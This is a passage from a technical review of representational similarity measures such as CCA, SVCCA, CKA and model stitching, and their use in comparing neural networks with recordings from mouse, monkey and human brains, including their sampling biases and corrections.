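Klabunde and colleagues checked that ReSi's groups of networks behaved differently, but they acknowledge that two networks with the same behavior can still work differently inside. A score that detects such a difference will do worse on ReSi's tests. The researchers also examined only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order.

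### From similar representations to similar function

Model stitching tests more directly whether two representations are interchangeable. It connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer, usually a linear map, and measures the accuracy of the result. Balogh and Jelasity show that stitching is not a reliable standard either. They trained the connecting layer for accuracy and stitched together layers of a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Stitching failed this check for 36% of the ResNet layers and 76% of the vision transformer layers. The connecting layer often produced activations that led to correct answers but were unlike those the last part of the network normally receives.

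The problem largely disappeared when they fitted the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's activations, without regard to accuracy. In the sensitivity and specificity tests, the accuracy of networks stitched this way had rank correlations of at least 0.86 in all twelve cases. The fit is a linear regression, so it is unaffected by invertible linear changes to only one of the two networks' activations. But for the vision transformers, this method found the corresponding layer in only 11.9% of cases, little better than guessing.

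In 2026, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* connected stitching to similarity scores through usable information, the amount by which the best predictor from a chosen family reduces uncertainty about a target. If the target is another representation and we measure uncertainty by squared error, usable information is the share of the target's variance that this predictor explains. The paper computes this share for predicting each representation from the other and takes the lower value as the similarity.

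Its experiments covered 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. In every pair, linear maps gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with overall scaling and then rotations alone. Two representations can therefore be nearly identical when any linear map is allowed but quite different when only rotations are.

In fully connected networks, the similarity based on rotation and scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in linear CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. The paper attributes SVCCA's weaker fit to the directions it discards. However, the comparison favors scores that ignore only rotation and scale, because the reference similarity allows only those two transformations. It does not show how well SVCCA measures the information available to an unrestricted linear readout.

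The paper also tested whether similar representations support the same predictions. As similarity approached 1, stitched networks almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did too, because two networks can share all the information a task requires and still differ in other ways. The task also matters. On CIFAR-100, which sorts images into 100 classes and 20 broader groups, stitching nearly always worked at least as well for the groups as for the classes.

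A score very close to 1 is therefore good evidence that two networks can perform the same task, while a low score is weak evidence that they cannot. How close to 1 it must be depends on which score is used. In Ding and colleagues' deletion test, the probe lost 17 percentage points of accuracy before the change in linear CKA exceeded the difference between two random starts. The evidence linking similarity to function comes only from comparisons between image classifiers of the same general type, none of them transformers.

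Because the result depends on the family of predictors, the paper rejects the idea of a universal similarity score and leaves the choice of family to the researcher. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* similarly notes that a rise in one score does not mean that every aspect of two representations is converging. The most relevant evidence for choosing a score is a test that resembles the intended use and has a similar ratio of inputs to neurons. Success at layer matching is weak evidence about whether a linear map can translate between two models, and a good result with 75,804 tokens may not hold in a study with 872 sentences.

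## What CCA shows when brains are compared

A researcher can run a network on millions of inputs, but an animal or a person in an experiment sees far fewer. The Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey of the mouse visual cortex, covers almost 60,000 neurons from 243 mice, but the mice saw only 118 natural photographs. When neurons outnumber inputs, CCA gives every comparison a perfect score. Each experiment also records only a small fraction of the cells in a region, and whitening amplifies the noise in their responses, which vary from one showing of the same photograph to the next.

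Neuroscientists still use CCA because they rarely know which neurons correspond. An electrode may pick up different cells from one day to the next, no cell in one monkey has a known counterpart in another, and the units of an artificial network do not represent particular cells. CCA requires only that the rows of the two datasets match, and here each row can be an image or a moment in a movement.

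CCA is a familiar tool in research on movement but is less common in comparisons of vision or language models with brains. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, name RSA, CKA and linear regression as the typical choices. Harvey and colleagues group CCA with regression because both fit a map between two sets of neurons, while RSA and CKA compare tables of relations between inputs. Researchers usually want to know how well a model predicts the brain, which regression measures directly, whereas CCA treats the model and the brain alike.

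### Reducing the dimensions first

Brain studies usually apply PCA to each recording and run CCA on a small, fixed number of components. This is SVCCA with the number of directions chosen in advance. It helps with the Allen data, which cover only 118 images. Without it, any region with at least 117 recorded neurons would match any wide network layer perfectly. Using 40 components on each side lowers the null baseline of R²_CCA from 1 to 40/117, or 0.34. That is still high, and it corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.52 between unrelated representations. With ten components, the baseline of R²_CCA would be 0.09.

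Reducing the data with PCA before CCA loses whatever lies in the discarded components. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* does this to keep CCA from fitting noise when comparing a model of a brain circuit with recordings from two monkeys. It keeps 21 components for each monkey and 14 for the model, which hold 95% of the variance across different reaches. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, kept ten components, which held only about 60% of the variance. They did not average over repeated trials, so part of the missing 40% is variation from trial to trial. The rest may be real activity, and PCA cannot separate the two. It could therefore discard a faint signal that matters for behavior, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

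### A network that controls muscles

CCA can distinguish models that perform a task equally well. Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, recorded 161 neurons in the motor cortex of one monkey and 307 in another while the animals made 27 kinds of reach, some curving around barriers. They also recorded the main muscles of the upper arm. They then trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to produce the recorded muscle activity, without training them to match the neural recordings.

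Researchers trained one network with penalties that favored simple dynamics and another without penalties. Both reproduced the muscle activity with the same error, 7% for the first monkey and 3% for the second. But the first ten canonical correlations with the first monkey's motor cortex averaged 0.74 for the network trained with penalties and between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives: the network trained without them, an untrained network, and two models whose units responded to features of the hand's movement, such as its velocity.

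Every model had at least one very high canonical correlation because all of them shared the basic change from preparation to movement, so the highest correlation alone would not have distinguished them. The untrained network is a useful baseline because it received the same inputs as the trained networks, and Sussillo and colleagues had derived those inputs from the monkeys' neural activity during preparation. Even without training, then, the network had some similarity to the brain, so 0.74 is best compared with the 0.49 to 0.59 of the alternatives rather than with zero.

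The cortex resembled the simple network more than it resembled the muscle activity, so the similarity did not come only from the network reproducing that activity. During training, the network's fit to the muscle activity soon stopped improving, while its similarity to the cortex kept rising as the penalties made its dynamics simpler. In an analysis that did not use CCA, the simple network was also closer to the cortex than the network without penalties was. The main oscillations had frequencies of 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 cycles per second in the cortex, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9 in the simple network, and 1.3, 0.8 and 0.6 in the network without penalties.

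Researchers still use CCA in this way to check their models. For example, *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* uses it to verify that networks trained on reaching have dynamics like those in a monkey's motor cortex.

### Matching mouse visual areas to network layers

The Allen recordings can also be used to ask which layer of an image classifier each visual area most resembles. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization of Mouse Visual Cortex*, pooled neurons recorded in the same area across experiments and averaged each neuron's responses to repeated showings of the same photograph. They compared six areas with every layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, using both SVCCA, with 40 components, and a form of RSA. They also computed both scores after shuffling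 the images, an essential control because the null baseline is high.

All six areas matched the middle layers best. The primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, matched an earlier layer than the other five areas, which had no clear order among themselves. Shi and colleagues concluded that the mouse visual system is organized more in parallel than as a long chain of stages. Two areas had the lowest scores on both measures, which might mean they serve a purpose other than recognizing objects.

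The agreement between SVCCA and RSA makes it unlikely that whitening produced the main pattern. The depth of the best-matching layer is harder to interpret, because the best match moved to deeper layers when Shi and colleagues gave the network higher-resolution images. Depth may therefore partly reflect how much of the image each unit covers, rather than how complex its responses are.

### The same movement on different days and in different animals

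Because CCA finds matching directions as well as scores, it can map one recording into the coordinates of another. Gallego and colleagues used it in 2020 to align a monkey's motor cortex activity across days, and Safaie and colleagues extended the method to align activity between animals.

In their main experiment, monkeys moved a handle from the center of a workspace to one of eight targets. The researchers reduced each session to ten principal components and took 15 reaches to each target. They divided 450 milliseconds of each reach into 15 time bins, which gave 1,800 rows. They then paired each reach with another animal's reach to the same target and summarized each comparison by the mean of the four highest canonical correlations.

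Across 126 pairs of sessions, these correlations were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from a single session. Safaie and colleagues also trained decoders to predict one monkey's hand movements from aligned activity. These decoders worked on another monkey almost as well as decoders trained and tested on the same animal. But the 126 pairs come from 21 sessions and only three monkeys, so they provide much less evidence than 126 independent pairs would.

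High correlations could also arise without shared dynamics. Eight target averages, once centred, span at most seven dimensions. If they span all seven in both animals, an invertible linear map can turn one set into the other, however differently the two are arranged. CCA on the averages alone would then find a perfect match, so evidence of shared dynamics must come from how activity changes over time. Safaie and colleagues tested for this by finding the best map for activity averaged over time and applying it to the full time courses. The correlations fell well below those from the usual alignment. The similarity also held for as many as 29 matched kinds of movement in another task, where monkeys reached to a series of random targets.

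Smoothing the firing rates could also have produced false similarity. Smoothed rates change little from one 30-millisecond bin to the next, so 1,800 rows contain far fewer than 1,800 independent observations. To account for this, Safaie and colleagues generated random data with the same covariances across time, neurons and conditions as the recordings. These data aligned significantly less well than the recordings did. In perhaps the most convincing control, activity was much less similar between two related tasks in one monkey than between two monkeys performing the same task.

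Safaie and colleagues repeated the main analysis with Procrustes and got largely similar results. A rotation therefore explained most of the match among the ten retained components, and the freedom to stretch each direction mattered little. The dispute over invertible linear changes makes almost no practical difference for these data.

The similarity was lower between mice that reached for and pulled a joystick than between monkeys, and the mice also moved less consistently. It also appeared in the mouse striatum, a deep brain region with no direct connection to the spinal cord. In monkeys, it was present even while they were planning a movement, so feedback from the moving arm cannot fully explain it.

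Safaie and colleagues attribute the shared dynamics to the wiring plan that members of a species inherit. To support this, they trained artificial networks on the reaching task and penalized some of them for canonical correlations with an ordinary trained network. The penalized networks made the same movements with different internal dynamics, so similar behavior does not require similar dynamics. But ordinary networks with different random starts resembled each other more than the penalized ones did, although they had inherited nothing and shared only a design and a task. The simulation therefore does not show whether shared dynamics come from an inherited plan or from a common tendency of learning to find the same solution.

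Within one recording session the neurons stay the same, so activity from different tasks can be compared in a space with one axis per neuron. This is impossible between animals. CCA uses a space with one axis per input instead. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* measures principal angles in the neuron space. The 12-dimensional subspaces that held most of the neural activity were much better aligned across tasks than the four-dimensional subspaces of muscle activity, so similar muscle patterns do not account for the similar orientation of the neural subspaces.

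The longest recordings come from people. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable over several years* describes two participants who imagined moving an arm to follow a cursor. One took part on 143 days over a span of 1,106, and the other on 73 days over a span of 871. The researchers applied PCA to each day's data, aligned every pair of days with CCA, and tested whether a classifier trained on one day could identify the imagined direction on the other.

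This kind of alignment needs matched rows, so we must know which direction the person was imagining in each trial used for it. A brain-controlled device would need a short calibration with known movements before it could reuse an old decoder. With only four directions, as for the first participant, success on a new day shows that the directions remain distinguishable, but it is weak evidence that their arrangement has stayed the same, because four averages are even easier to map onto each other than eight. Safaie and colleagues found that using separate trials for alignment, training and testing hardly reduced their decoders' accuracy, which rules out the simplest form of overfitting.

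### Many people at once

Ordinary CCA compares two data sets at a time, so comparing eight people would take 28 analyses, each with its own set of directions. Multi-view CCA finds a single set of components that correlate across all the data sets. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used a version of it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner, including 1,000 that all eight saw.

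For each person and brain region, they first made a table of how dissimilar the responses to every pair of images were. They then applied multi-view CCA to these tables, rather than to the scanner's raw measurements, to find what the tables had in common. This avoids matching voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, but it makes the result depend on distances between the responses to different images, which invertible linear changes can alter.

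The main shared component differed among three parts of the cortex. In the early visual areas, the first two components did not group the images by content. In a region on the underside of the brain, the main component ordered the images from wide scenes to single objects. In a region on the side, the first component separated images with people or animals from the rest.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla then removed the first component and again measured how similar the dissimilarity tables were across people. Similarity fell by 30.4% in the side region, 8.0% in the early visual areas and 3.7% in the region underneath. Some drop was inevitable because the component was selected for being shared, so the informative result is the difference between regions. A simpler test that does not use CCA supports this difference. Similarity in the side region was much lower for images without people or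 animals. The region also did not stand out in a second data set, which contained mostly pictures of single objects.

### Too few neurons

Recording only a few neurons tends to lower SVCCA and CKA scores. Shi and colleagues measured the effect by comparing VGG16 with random samples of its own units. The scores came close to their full values with about 2,000 units, and about 1,000 were enough to identify the right layer. In some analyses of mice, they drew 2,000 neurons with replacement from groups smaller than that. Such a draw from a group of 900 contains only about 800 different neurons, fewer than either threshold.

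Plain CCA need not have this problem. If every neuron in a region is a linear combination of a model's units, so is every neuron in a sample of 20. With enough inputs and no noise, CCA gives a score of 1 for both the sample and the whole region. Running PCA first lowers the score, because the leading components of a small sample differ from those of the region.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains this with random matrix theory. What its authors call CCA is SVCCA with ten components on each side, summarized by the mean squared correlation. Let M̃ be the table of squared correlations between the components of the whole region and those of the model, and let Q hold the squared correlations between the components of the sample and those of the region. The expected measured table is then

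M = Q M̃.

With many neurons, the leading part of Q is close to the identity matrix, and M is close to M̃. With few neurons, each component of the sample becomes a mixture of many components of the region, which physicists call delocalization. Suppose the region's first component matches the model's perfectly, but the sample's first component has a squared correlation of only 0.6 with the region's, and the rest lies in directions unrelated to the model. The measured match is 0.6. Components with low variance mix first. In the simplest case, with one strong direction among many weak ones of equal variance, the strong direction's variance must exceed a sharp threshold, set by the ratio of stimuli to neurons, or the sample's leading components will contain almost no trace of it.

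This loss can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulation, one model matched an artificial brain on its first three components, and a second matched it on the next three. The second model had the higher true similarity, but its measured similarity was lower with 30 neurons and 200 stimuli.

The proposed correction works in three steps:

1. Assume that the region's variances fall off as a power law, and estimate how steeply from the sample.
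2. Compute Q from the estimated variances and the numbers of neurons and stimuli.
3. Find the table M̃, with entries between 0 and 1, for which QM̃ comes closest to the measured M.

When two simulated populations were identical, the corrected score was close to 1 even with about 20 neurons. The researchers also compared 20 of 103 neurons from the monkey visual area V2 with many vision models. The correction raised the scores consistently and changed some rankings. Since nobody knows the true similarity between V2 and these models, the simulations are better evidence that the correction is accurate. The correction also assumes that averaging over trials has removed most of the noise, and it can recover only the leading components.

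The number of neurons needed depends on how quickly the variance falls off across components. Safaie and colleagues still found shared dynamics with about 20 neurons per monkey, a hundredth of the 2,000 that Shi and colleagues recommend. Motor cortex activity during reaching is smooth and has few dominant components, and Safaie and colleagues averaged only the four best-matching pairs.

### Too few stimuli

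Having too few neurons lowers scores, but having too few stimuli raises them, and switching from CCA to linear CKA does not solve the second problem. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of other widths. An approximate formula they quote gives an expected CKA of 0.07 when the second table has 10 columns and 0.71 when it has 250,000.

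Differences in width between a network's layers can create false trends. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with scanner data for 720 images and with magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 images. Standard CKA rose across the layers of both classifiers, even after the researchers shuffled the brain responses. The correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled order for the scanner data, and the two scored the same for the magnetic recordings.

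A bias-corrected version of CKA removed the effect of width and was sensitive only to the true pairing of images with brain responses. Murphy and colleagues recommend using it with shuffled and random controls. Many recordings have both too few neurons and too few stimuli. These shortages bias the score in opposite directions, so an uncorrected score could be too high or too low.

### High scores without the task information

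Even an accurate score can be high for two systems that differ in what matters for a task. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys, using five data sets and several scores, including linear CKA, Procrustes and regression. During this process, they tested whether a linear classifier could decode the task from the artificial data, for instance whether the monkey was attending to color or to motion.

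The threshold for a good score depended on the measure and the data set. In one data set, the score at which the artificial data held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For Procrustes, that score was about 0.5 in this data set but more than 0.8 in another. In the second data set, linear CKA and ordinary regression scores came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. The optimization had reproduced the largest components first, and part of the task information lay in smaller ones. Optimizing for Procrustes reproduced the smaller components earlier.

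Cloos and colleagues did not test CCA. A plain CCA score of 1 between representations of equal width would rule out this failure, because a linear classifier could then read the same information from both. A score of 1 after PCA reduces the data to ten components would not rule it out, because the discarded components may contain the task information.

### Telling models and brain regions apart

Wu and colleagues tested whether similarity scores recover known groups of models. They grouped 35 vision models, all trained on the same image collection, into families by architecture and training method. For each score, they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. A higher d′ means the score separates the families more clearly.

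| Score | d′ for model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of single units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the scores that fit a map between units, separation between model families declined as the allowed maps became more flexible. Linear invariance would produce this pattern if the families contain much the same linearly available information and differ mainly in how they arrange it. A low d′ would then correctly reflect the shared information, though the score would still fail to identify a model's family. Wu and colleagues offer both shared information and limitations of the scores as possible explanations, and don't decide between them. Combining all the scores into one similarity network gave a d′ of 12.42, so the scores must contain partly different information.

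Wu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could separate ten regions of the visual cortex across four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Scores that preserve distances or the tuning of single units again did better than regression. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the large number of voxels relative to the 1,000 images had inflated both. Their version of SVCCA kept 99% of the variance, which can leave hundreds of components. With 20 components per region, the null baseline of R²_CCA would have been only 0.02, so CCA could still be tested this way if the data were first reduced, as they are in studies of the motor cortex.
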